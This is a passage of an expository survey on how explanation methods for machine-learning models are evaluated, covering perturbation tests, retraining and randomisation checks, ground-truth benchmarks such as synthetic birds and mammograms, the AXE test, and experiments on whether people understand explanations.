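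Both sets of neutral values at least describe possible applicants, but an image with a third of its squares filled with random colours could not be a real photograph. If a network's confidence drops sharply on such an image, the curve looks the same whether the replaced squares held the evidence or the network is simply failing on an unfamiliar kind of image.

Researchers can try to choose replacements that disturb the model less. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) did this in *DocXEval*, which tested explanations for models that read scanned documents. They replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of each document with several candidate fillers and kept the one that lowered the model's performance least, which was a special mask symbol for text and an average image for page images. They reasoned that every filler removes information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes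 from the input looking strange. This is sensible, but a filler may also lower performance less because it leaves some information in place.

### Infidelity

Deletion curves ignore the size of the attributions. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the numbers themselves by treating an attribution as a prediction of how the output will change:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

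Here x is the input, f is the model's output, and I is a random change that the test subtracts from the input. The predicted fall in the output, φ·I, is the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by the change in that feature. The test compares this with the actual fall, and a perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero.

For this formula, an attribution has to be a rate per unit of the feature. The gradient already is one. Applicant 1's Shapley values become rates when we divide them by his scores, which gives 0.55 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments. Suppose that I removes debt, missed payments or both, with equal probability:

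| Removed | Actual fall in risk | Gradient's prediction | Shapley values' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Infidelity** | | **0.27** | **0.14** |

The Shapley values are better on this test. But if the perturbation I lowers the scores by only 0.05, the gradient predicts every change exactly and has an infidelity of zero, while the Shapley values do not. The choice of I therefore determines which explanation scores better. Small perturbations keep the input realistic but test only the model's behaviour close to the applicant, while large ones test what would happen without a feature but risk creating unrealistic inputs.

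Infidelity also assumes that the effects of different features are additive. In the table they aren't, so no pair of numbers can predict all three results. The pair with the lowest infidelity, 0.09, assigns 0.4 of the risk to debt and 0.3 to missed payments, and their total of 0.7 doesn't match the applicant's risk.

The results below depend on two versions of the test. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of features and compares the sum of their attributions with the fall in the output. The noisy-baseline version replaces the whole input at once with a neutral input plus random noise, so it mainly checks whether the attributions add up to the right total and hardly checks how they divide that total among the features.

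### Removing features and retraining

If strange inputs are the problem, one remedy is to make them familiar. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts how Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that a fall in the output after a deletion may only reflect an unfamiliar input. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has three steps:

1. In every input, remove the k% of features with the highest attributions.
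2. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data.
3. Compare its predictive accuracy on test data with that of a model whose training data had a random k% of features removed.

If the attributions found the important features, predictive accuracy should fall much further than it does after removing features at random. The reverse test, Keep And Retrain, keeps only the top-ranked features and checks whether a new model can still learn from them.

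Gaps were present throughout the new model's training, so they no longer disrupt its predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests for this reason. ROAR requires a full training run for every point on the curve, so researchers have used it only at small scale.

A more serious problem is that ROAR tests a retrained model, not the one that made the decision. The lender's model, for example, relied more on debt than on repayments, although the two scores are practically equal. If the lender removes debt from the data and retrains, the new model can learn to predict just as well from repayments. Predictive accuracy then doesn't fall, so an explanation that correctly ranks debt first fails the test. ROAR measures whether the top-ranked features hold information that is missing from the rest of the data, not whether the original model relied on them.

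A retrained network can also learn from clues that the test itself introduces. If an attribution method picks out the outline of a dog and the test blanks out those pixels, the new network could learn to recognise the dog from the shape of the gap. And because ROAR needs the whole dataset, it only measures how accurate an attribution method is in general, not whether the explanation given to applicant 1 is accurate.

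### Scrambling the model's weights

The randomisation checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 are much less demanding. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Replacing them with random numbers erases what the network learned, so an explanation of its output should change. A heat map that stays the same can't have depended on anything the network had learned. For example, a program that only traces the edges in a photograph will produce the same outline of a dog for a trained network and a randomised one.

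Researchers still use the check. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* adds random noise to a network's layers and calculates the Spearman correlation between the attributions before and after. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. A high correlation is a bad sign because it means the ranking barely changed even though the network was altered.

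But a low correlation is weak evidence that a method reflects the model, because a method that assigned random numbers to the pixels would also have a correlation near zero and pass. A high correlation doesn't prove that a method ignores the model either. Some methods multiply the gradient by the feature's value, so a black pixel with a value of zero gets an attribution of zero under any weights. Part of the ranking then stays the same after the weights are scrambled, even though the method responded correctly to the change in the gradient. The check is useful for finding methods that ignore the model, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

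### Small changes to the input

For consistency, the most common automated test is maximum sensitivity:

maximum sensitivity = the largest ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ for any input y within a distance r of x

This measure is the largest change in the explanation that a small change in the input can cause. Unlike the change ratio used earlier, it is not divided by the distance between the inputs. Within a distance of 0.1 of applicant 1, the largest change is 1.41 for the gradient and about 0.1 for the Shapley values.

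Nobody can check every nearby input, so evaluators try a few at random and report the largest change in the attributions. Saifullah and colleagues used ten randomly altered versions of each document. Because hundreds of words and image patches can all change at once, ten attempts will rarely find the worst case, so the reported figure is a lower bound. Like the change ratio, maximum sensitivity depends on the scale of a method's attributions.

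The example of the lender's two applicants showed that explanations of similar cases can differ and all be correct, which Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) doubt in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*. A high maximum sensitivity is therefore a reason to look for a sharp bend in the model, and it counts against the explanation only if there isn't one.

### Repeated runs

Some methods can give different explanations for the same input. LIME fits its simple model to random variations of the input, so its attributions can change between runs. To measure this, a tester explains one input several times and averages the distance between the first explanation and the others. Dai and colleagues call the result "consistency", but it measures agreement across reruns. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) lists it as "identity", the requirement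 that identical examples have identical explanations.

Dai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which repeated requests often produced drastically different explanations. They found less variation in their own experiments, which tested six explanation methods on logistic regressions and small neural networks, using data on credit, student performance and reoffending. LIME's explanations barely changed between runs, and only those from MAPLE, another method that fits a simple model around one input, often varied more.

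The number of features may explain the difference. A few thousand random variations can cover a table with twenty columns fairly well, but not a scanned page. Saifullah and colleagues allowed 200 samples for LIME and for Kernel SHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, on documents that could have hundreds or thousands of features. They concluded that this was too few for reliable Shapley values, and that LIME has the same limitation. Variation from random sampling also raises a method's maximum sensitivity, so a developer should measure it first. Otherwise, it will look like a response to the change in the input.

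The rerun test is easy to pass. A gradient is the same on every run, whether or not it is a good explanation. A developer can also fix the random seed so that LIME gives the same explanation on every run, but that explanation still depends just as much on which random samples were drawn.

Dai and colleagues mainly tested whether explanations are worse for some groups of people, which an overall average can hide. For accuracy, they added noise to every feature except the five with the highest attributions and measured how far the prediction moved. The size of this change differed significantly between the sexes, or between racial groups, in 11 of 36 comparisons. They also used a variant of maximum sensitivity that averages the changes instead of taking the largest, and found significant differences in 5 of 36 comparisons. Across all their measures, 30 of 162 comparisons were significant, when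 about eight would be expected by chance.

These differences can come from the model rather than the explanations. If a model's output changes more sharply with its inputs for one group, the same amount of noise moves that group's predictions further, even if every explanation names the right five features. The test is best used as a warning to examine both the model and the explanations for that group.

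### Why tests rank explanations differently

These tests may give the highest score to different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues call two tests *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, there is a pair of explanations that the tests rank in opposite orders of accuracy.

Their example has a model with four features, all switched on, and an output of 20. Removing a feature means switching it off. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations compete, and each one's rationale consists of its two highest-ranked features:

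| Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each test. The infidelity test here removes one feature at a time, and the first explanation predicts every change perfectly. But features 1 and 2 produce an output of only 1 on their own, so that explanation has the worst sufficiency score. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, which lowers the output sharply, so the third explanation scores best on comprehensiveness. The model is not abnormal, because switching a feature on never lowers its output. Its features have little effect until enough of them are present.

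To show where such tests part ways, Shanklin and colleagues describe each one by three choices:

- *Comparisons*: which altered inputs does the test run through the model?
- *Assessment*: what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour?
- *Aggregation*: how does the test combine the results into one number?

They describe eight published tests in this way, including these six:

| Test | Comparisons | Response that counts in favour | Aggregation |
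|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | the output changes by the predicted amount | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | the output falls more when the attributions are larger | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | the output falls | one comparison |
| Deletion curve | top features removed step by step | the output falls | average |
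| Sufficiency | everything except the rationale removed | the output stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion curve | top features restored step by step | the output is high | average |

Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve differ only in their comparisons, so we might expect them to agree often. Infidelity and sufficiency differ in both their comparisons and their assessment. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input. Randomisation checks don't fit either, because they also change the model.

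However, rank non-equivalence is a weak condition. A single example establishes it, so it shows that two tests can disagree, but not how often they do.

### How far the tests agree in practice

*DocXEval* provides evidence on real models. Saifullah and colleagues applied 13 attribution methods to four networks: BERT and RoBERTa, which read only text; LiLT, which also uses the layout; and LayoutLMv3, which uses the page image as well. The eight datasets covered three tasks, namely sorting documents into types, labelling the words on forms and receipts, and answering questions about a page. They scored the explanations with 17 metrics and calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings that different metrics produced:

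| Metrics | Agreement between their rankings |
|---|---|
| Deletion curve, gap between two deletion curves, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimation | strong |
| Sensitivity-N with other accuracy metrics | moderate, about 0.5–0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | weak, and only with faithfulness estimation |
| Infidelity (noisy-baseline version) and monotonicity | none with other accuracy metrics |
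| Three measures of how few features an explanation uses | moderate, about 0.54–0.66 |

The strong agreement in the first row is encouraging, but these metrics are not independent. Saifullah and colleagues calculated the gap between deletion curves directly from the deletion results. Their version of sufficiency restores features step by step, which makes it an insertion curve. All five metrics use the same fillers, so a filler that creates misleading inputs can distort all of them in the same way.

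Monotonicity and infidelity, the two metrics that agreed with none of the others, had visible faults. Monotonicity restores features from the least to the most important and gives a score of 1 if the output rises at every step, and 0 otherwise. Most explanations scored 0, since a single small dip is enough to produce that score. Infidelity gave nearly the same score to every method except the two based on attention weights. Saifullah and colleagues judged both metrics unreliable for this purpose. Their judgment of infidelity applies to the noisy-baseline version. Sensitivity-N, another version of the same formula, agreed moderately well with the other metrics.

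Even on many of the good metrics, the differences between most methods were not statistically significant. Saifullah and colleagues advise testing on several models and datasets before preferring one method to another.

They prefer occlusion, which slides a window over the document, replaces what is inside it with the filler and records how the output changes. Occlusion was among the best methods on accuracy, and its explanations were short and readable. But part of its success on accuracy is close to circular, because the faithfulness estimation metric replaces one group of features at a time with the same filler and checks whether the falls in the output match the attributions. Feature ablation, which is similar to occlusion, calculates its attributions in almost exactly this way, and both methods did far better on that metric than the rest. Integrated Gradients and raw attention weights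 lacked this advantage but were still among the four best methods on accuracy overall.

Three of the highest-scoring methods also gave conflicting explanations of the same model. Saifullah and colleagues looked at the top tenth of the features in each explanation of how LayoutLMv3 sorted documents from the large RVL-CDIP collection. The share that came from the page image was 18% with Integrated Gradients, 59% with occlusion and 83% with raw attention. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model relies mostly on the words or the image, depending on the method.

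### Unreliable tests, or different questions?

One possible explanation for this disagreement is that the tests are poor measures. Shanklin and colleagues cite several studies that suggest this. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed reliability checks from psychology and found that metrics for heat maps did not measure the same thing. In 2025, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some accuracy metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". The same year, Azzolin and colleagues doubted whether accuracy was a sensible design goal at all for graph neural networks, which process data about connected items.

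Shanklin and colleagues defend the other reading, that the tests measure different legitimate things. They argue mainly that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and that most explanations do not. "Debt" could mean that debt was enough for applicant 1's refusal, which is true, or that the lender would have approved him without it, which is false. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagreed about "debt" because they test these different claims, so a better instrument would not make them agree. On this view, the developer should ask which claim the reader will take the explanation to make, and choose the test that checks it.

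Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the tests share one standard, since all of them check a claim against the model's outputs. This argument is less convincing, because their scheme includes only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs, so the shared standard follows from the selection. Someone who thinks an accurate explanation must describe the network's internal calculation would reject that standard, and Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of test they studied.

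Each reading fits some of the cases. Monotonicity's long run of zeros is a fault in the test, because a single dip in the output doesn't disprove any useful claim about a model. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict because they measure different things. Disagreements over the neutral value can be of either kind. A borrower might ask how they compare with someone who has no debt or with an average applicant, and these are different questions. For a credit-refusal notice, there are reasons to prefer a comparison with someone who only just qualified. But few people care how a network would respond to a photograph with grey squares instead of black ones, so if that choice changes which explanation scores best, the test is unreliable.

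The second reading does let developers pick the test that makes their method look best. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report and justify the three choices behind a test so that others can challenge them. It would also help if evaluators fixed those choices before seeing the scores.

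## Tests on data where the right explanation is known

When two tests disagree about which explanation of an ordinary trained model is more accurate, there is no known right answer to settle the matter. Some researchers therefore build the data or the model themselves, so that they know which features matter. They then measure how closely an explanation matches this known answer, usually called the "ground truth" or "reference explanation".

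### Known models and known data

The simplest model with a known right explanation is linear. If a lender calculates risk as 0.6 × debt + 0.4 × missed payments, anyone can read the weights from the formula, and an explanation that cites the applicant's age is wrong because age isn't in it. *Evaluation of Local Model-Agnostic Explanations Using Ground Truth* (Akhavan Rahnama, Butepage and colleagues, 2021) scores LIME and SHAP against reference explanations taken from two simple statistical models, logistic regression and naive Bayes.

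The public benchmark *OpenXAI* (2022) also scores attributions against the coefficients of a logistic regression. On its synthetic data, the gradient ranked every pair of features in the same order as the coefficients, while random attributions ranked about half of the pairs correctly. This match was almost guaranteed, because the gradient of a logistic regression is its coefficients all multiplied by the same positive number. The result shows that the scoring works, but it isn't evidence of how well the gradient performs on a neural network.

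In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) generated artificial classifiers whose reasons for their decisions are known by design. He objected to the common practice of judging an explanation by how well it reproduces the model's outputs. According to Stefanowski, Guidotti's experiments showed that this practice can mislead. Rule-based methods failed to find all the features in the true rule as the number of features grew, and attribution methods overlooked relevant features or weighted them wrongly.

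Knowing what the data contains is a weaker basis for testing explanations than knowing what the model uses. Suppose a researcher adds an artificial lesion to an X-ray and trains a network to detect it. The researcher knows where the lesion is, but not whether the network uses it. If the software that draws lesions also brightens the tissue around them, the network may rely on the brightening. A heat map that marks the brightened tissue would then be accurate, but the test would count it as an error. A method that marks any compact bright spot would also do well on this test without using any information from the network.

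Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make the same distinction between ground truth about how the data were generated and ground truth about what the model does. Only the second can show that an explanation is accurate. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which a trained model did not match the importance scores built into its training data. An explanation that disagrees with those scores may therefore describe the model correctly.

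Researchers can reduce this risk by checking what the model learned before they score any explanation. *AIDE* (2024) did this for explanations that consist of training examples. It planted rules in the training data, such as "all French messages are spam", and first measured how well the model applied them to new messages. If the model classifies a French message as spam, a good explanation should include French training messages labelled as spam, which support the output, and French messages with the opposite label, which count against it. This is one of the few known-answer tests relevant to traceability to the training data, because it checks whether an explanation identifies the examples from which the model learned the rule.

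### Measuring the overlap

For images, the most common score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that the explanation and the reference share ÷ area that either of them covers

If a lesion fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the explanation marks a square of the same size 5 pixels too far to the left, the two squares share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so the IoU is 0.33. A perfect match scores 1, and a square that doesn't overlap the lesion scores 0, no matter how close it is.

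IoU needs regions with definite edges, so an evaluator must first decide which part of a heat map counts as marked. Other measures use the heat map's values directly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a similarity score that scales the explanation and the reference so that each sums to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature. The score ranges from 0, when the attributions have no features in common, to 1, when they are identical.

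### Removing parts from artificial birds

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds that Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each bird has a body, beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the combination of parts determines its species. To find out how much the wings matter to a trained network, the evaluator draws the same bird without wings and records how far the network's output falls. This fall is the reference, and because it measures the network's own behaviour, it is valid even if the network has learned the wrong thing.

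This is a perturbation test with realistic altered inputs. Removing the wings reveals the background behind them instead of leaving grey squares, and the network's training data included birds with missing parts.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to three other kinds of data. They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes. They turned each outline into a time series by recording the distance from the bird's centre to every point along its edge. They also made a table with three features, in which the reference is the change in the output when one feature drops by a hundredth of its range. Then they scored nine explanation methods, including these five:

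| Method | Silhouettes (similarity) | Silhouettes (AUC) | Time series (similarity) | Table (similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | – | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | – |

RISE hides random parts of the input many times and averages the effects. The AUC column shows how well a method ranks relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

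On silhouettes, the two scores rank the methods in opposite orders. LIME is last on similarity and first on AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and Kernel SHAP first cut the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background. Both methods rarely mark empty background, but they don't identify the right part of the bird. The similarity scores also vary so much from image to image (the standard deviation for the gradient is 0.43) that the small gaps between methods mean little.

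The gradient's score of 0.98 on the tabular data is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the reference lowers each feature by a hundredth of its range, which is almost the same as computing a gradient. Some of the low scores may be due to the settings. Kernel SHAP used only 25 samples per image, and it treated every point in a time series, up to 1,251 of them, as a separate feature.

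Removing one part at a time can also miss a reason that was sufficient for the decision. For the two-score lender, removing applicant 1's debt lowers his risk by 0.1 and removing his missed payments doesn't lower it at all, so the reference is (1, 0) after scaling. The gradient matches this reference perfectly, while the Shapley values of 0.55 and 0.45 have a similarity of only 0.55, even though the reference omits the second sufficient reason for his refusal. Shanklin and colleagues argued that an accuracy test depends on a choice about what the explanation claims. An answer key taken from the model depends on the same choice.

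### The FDA researchers' mammography study

Four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, applied several kinds of test to one medical example. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, proposed four criteria for explanations in medical imaging. Their terms differ somewhat from the ones used here:

| Their criterion | Their question | Closest term here |
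|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do similar images get similar explanations? | consistency |
| Plausibility | Does the explanation match what an expert would mark? | plausibility |
| Fidelity | Does it agree with the mechanism the model used? | accuracy |
| Usefulness | Does it help a clinician do the task? | comprehensibility, in part |

None of the four criteria covers whether an explanation helps people find a fault in the inputs or the training data. Lago and colleagues mention that developers want explanations for debugging, but they designed the criteria for clinicians.

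Their case study used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. The model was Faster R-CNN, a standard network for finding objects in images. They had trained it on images of fatty breasts, where lesions stand out, using lesions with a 7 mm radius. It perfectly distinguished such images with a lesion from those without one, but did worse as breast density increased. For the test, they used lesions with a 5 mm radius so that the model would sometimes fail.

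The study compared two methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, that draw heat maps from a network's feature maps, the internal grids that record where in the image the network detected various patterns. Eigen CAM shows where the network is most active by finding the main pattern of activity across these grids, but it doesn't test whether that activity affects the output. Ablation CAM does test this, by switching off parts of the network one at a time and measuring how much each contributes to the output.

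#### Consistency

Lago and colleagues lowered the X-ray dose, which makes an image noisier, and rotated the images. They then rotated the resulting heat maps back and compared them with the original heat maps. Besides IoU, they used the mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

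The detector's predictive accuracy stayed stable, but all three measures fluctuated notably. Lago and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the explanations. That is reasonable for a small change in dose, but harder to accept for their example of a 50-degree rotation, which is much more than a slight movement of the patient. The network may also have found the lesion in different ways even though its predictive accuracy stayed stable, so some of the change in the heat maps could be accurate.

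#### Plausibility

To assess plausibility, Lago and colleagues drew a square around the most active point of each heat map and measured its overlap with the lesion. Ablation CAM did significantly better than Eigen CAM. The researchers suggest that Eigen CAM may miss a small lesion because it gives a more global picture of the image.

The study rightly describes its known-data test as a test of plausibility, because the lesion's position is certain but the detector's reliance on it isn't. The square also depends only on the heat map's peak, so a map with most of its heat elsewhere could still get full marks.

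#### Fidelity

The two fidelity tests did not use the known lesion as a reference. In one, Lago and colleagues randomised layers of the detector, and in the other they masked the area that the heat map marked as most important. After each change, they compared the new heat map with the old one and measured the detector's predictive accuracy. Ablation CAM's heat maps changed more consistently, and masking the area it had marked made the detector less accurate. Masking Eigen CAM's area had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that the area mattered less to the detector.

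The masking result is good evidence that Ablation CAM was the more accurate method here. The change in the heat maps is weaker evidence. In one of the paper's examples of high fidelity, masking changed the heat map a great deal but did not change the prediction, which would count against the explanation in a deletion test.

#### Usefulness and the order of the tests

Lago and colleagues define usefulness as clinical relevance together with how easily someone who isn't an AI expert can understand the explanation. They say that only a study with medical professionals can measure it, for instance one in which they do the task with and without the explanation, but they did not run such a study. They also leave the passing thresholds for all criteria to each application.

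They recommend testing consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and involving clinicians only if a method passes all three. This saves the clinicians' time, but testing plausibility before fidelity has a drawback. In their own example, a hypothetical classifier uses patient information in the background of the image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights this information has high fidelity and low plausibility, so evaluators could discard the method that exposed the fault before testing its fidelity. Testing fidelity before plausibility would avoid this.

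The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), keeps the criteria and the case study. Even this much testing is unusual in the field. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review with searches up to January 2026, found 14 eligible studies, five of which evaluated their explanations only qualitatively.

### The case against fixed reference explanations

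Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that evaluators should stop comparing explanations with a fixed answer. A model's coefficients provide the same reference for every applicant, whatever their circumstances, and the "correct" region of an image is the same for every model, even if a model used a different part of the image.

The linear lender illustrates the first objection. An applicant has a debt score of 0.2 and a missed-payments score of 0.8. Compared with someone who scores zero on both, debt adds 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to her risk and missed payments add 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. "Mainly missed payments" is a good explanation of her risk, but a benchmark that ranks features by their coefficients marks it as wrong because debt has the larger coefficient.

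Rawal and colleagues add that common agreement scores are too coarse, because many check only whether an explanation gives the features the same order or signs as the reference does. Any explanation then gets the same score for a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 as for one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature hardly matters in the former model and matters almost as much as the first feature in the latter. A measure that uses the sizes of the attributions would avoid this problem, which comes from the scores rather than from having a reference. Neither complaint about fixed answers applies to the bird tests, because they calculate a new reference for each image and each network.

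#### Why perturbation tests are no neutral substitute

Rawal and colleagues are just as critical of tests that perturb the input. Many of these tests, like infidelity, measure how well an attribution predicts the model's output at artificial points near the input. The attribution with the best score is by definition the one fitted to those same points, so the choice of points largely determines which method scores best. If the points come from random noise around the input, the top-scoring method is essentially LIME, and as the noise shrinks towards zero, it becomes the gradient. If the points come from replacing features with their average values, with suitable weights, the top-scoring method is SHAP.

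#### A test that uses only real cases

Their alternative, AXE, avoids both reference explanations and artificial inputs. It rests on the idea that a good explanation names the features that best predict the model's output:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions for a case.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar cases in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
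4. Repeat this for every case, and report how often the prediction is right.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate it with a model that answers "yes" whenever its first feature is positive and ignores the second. The data form four clusters, one for each combination of positive and negative values. If an explanation names the first feature, all the neighbours of a "yes" case are also "yes" cases, and the score is near 1. If it names the second, about half the neighbours are "no" cases, and the score is near 0.5. A perturbation test gives both explanations a score of zero until the added noise is large enough to change the model's answer, and by then many of the altered inputs no longer resemble the data.

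The main experiment on the AXE test used models from an earlier study that decide only by a protected feature, such as sex or race, but are designed to make LIME or SHAP attribute their decisions to a decoy feature. It covered ten combinations of model and data on credit and crime. In each, a good test should score explanations that name the protected feature higher than those that name a decoy. AXE did so in all ten. A test that perturbs the most important features failed in three, and one that perturbs the least important features failed in seven.

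Rawal and colleagues could confirm this success only because the models had been built to use a single feature, which showed them which explanations were right. Their argument counts against *fixed* references, but evaluators still need known answers to check a new test, as their own evidence shows.

AXE can also reward an explanation for naming a feature the model ignores, if that feature closely tracks one the model uses. Suppose a lender's model uses only debt, and monthly repayments are practically equal to debt for everyone in the data. The nearest applicants by repayments are then also the nearest by debt, so AXE gives a top score to an explanation that names repayments. Changing repayments alone would reveal the mistake, but AXE was designed to avoid such unrealistic inputs. The experiment was unlikely to expose this weakness because its decoys were poorer stand-ins for the protected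 feature, with AXE scores between 0.68 and 0.77, against 0.96 or more for the protected feature itself. AXE also ignores the signs of attributions, so it scores "debt raised your risk" and "debt lowered your risk" the same.

AXE is therefore better described as a test of whether an explanation would help someone predict the model's outputs. Such a test is useful, but Rudin's COMPAS example showed that a feature can predict a model's outputs without being one of its inputs.

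### From built models to real ones

A method's failure on a model whose workings are known is stronger evidence than a success. If the method misses a feature that the model certainly used, the mismatch can't be due to a misleading reference explanation, and users have reason to doubt the method on models they can't inspect. A success shows only that the method can be accurate on that kind of model.

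The bird tests suggest that success on one test carries over poorly to another. The gradient came close to a perfect score on a table with three features but was no better than guessing at ranking pixels in the silhouettes. Real models often have hundreds of inputs, and Guidotti found that rule-based methods miss more as features are added, which suggests that small benchmarks overstate how well these methods work. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not capture the complexity of real applications, and recommend using their tests alongside evaluation on real data.

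Planting a rule in real data makes the test more realistic. A hospital could add an artificial mark to the X-rays of sick patients, train a copy of its network on the data, confirm that the copy relies on the mark, and check whether the heat maps reveal it. If the heat maps don't reveal the mark, the hospital should not trust them to reveal a similar shortcut in the network it actually uses. The heat maps could also pass this test and still miss a kind of shortcut that wasn't planted, such as the network relying on a faint difference between two scanners.

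## Experiments on whether people understand explanations

A program can run all the tests described so far without involving anyone who will receive the explanations. Most published work uses only such tests, as Lago and colleagues' mammography study did. But a doctor may learn nothing from a heat map that matches a network's behaviour perfectly, so judging comprehensibility requires experiments with people. The results depend heavily on what the experimenters measure.

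### Four ways to measure comprehensibility

The easiest measure is a count of the explanation's features or rules, and there is some evidence that size matters. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, report that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that compactness mattered when people tried to predict a model's output. But a count doesn't reflect who is reading the explanation or how it is presented. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, point out that a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English. They also cite an experiment in which irrelevant details, such as word length, distorted what people understood from heat maps over text.

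Experimenters can also ask people to rate how well they understood an explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a 2026 study of seven kinds of explanation chart, adding text written by a language model raised these ratings by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. The increase doesn't show that people actually understood more. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that counterfactual explanations seem to raise such ratings consistently, but that several studies that tested people's understanding could not confirm any gain. In the loan-decision experiment of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), however, people who saw counterfactuals rated their understanding lower than people who saw feature-based explanations did.

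People may also prefer the less useful system. Schuff and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested two decision aids. Participants rated one as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other. Ratings are still worth collecting, because people won't use an explanation they dislike.

Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, tests understanding more directly. The experimenter must hide the output and choose a task that people can't do from general knowledge. If a network identifies dog breeds, someone who knows dogs can usually predict "husky" from the photograph without using the explanation. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, people predict how the output would change if the input changed. Neither test shows whether people can use what they have learned to make better decisions.

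The last option is to measure performance on a real task. This is closest to what most users want, but people can score better by trusting the model without understanding it. Suppose a loan officer makes the right decision on 75% of applications alone, and the lender's model is right on 85%. If an explanation leads her to follow the model every time, her score rises to 85% even though she has understood nothing. If she understood the model well enough to overrule some of its mistakes, she could do better than 85%. To distinguish trust from understanding, experimenters have to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong. Nofshin and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people perform worse because they relied on the AI too much.

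### Do explanations improve decisions?

The most recent overall estimate comes from a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026). On average, people given AI outputs with explanations performed better than people with no support, but only slightly better than people given the outputs alone, so most of the benefit came from the outputs. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate.

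In one experiment in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), people working with the AI did better than the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance compared with showing only the model's confidence. The comparison group matters because researchers who compared explanations only with no AI at all could have attributed the whole gain to the explanations.

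People can understand an explanation and still make only slightly better decisions, because it may tell them nothing they didn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-examined two earlier experiments. It calculated how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the information in people's unaided judgments, and how much better with the explanation as well. The explanations added very little for judging whether a film review was positive or negative, which people can do themselves, so it isn't surprising that participants hardly improved. For detecting deceptive texts, which is harder, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions.

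The paper suggests first testing people without explanations to find out what they lack, then choosing explanations that supply it. This seems sensible, and it would also keep experimenters from concluding that a clear explanation failed when people could already do the task without one.

### Do people understand accurate explanations better?

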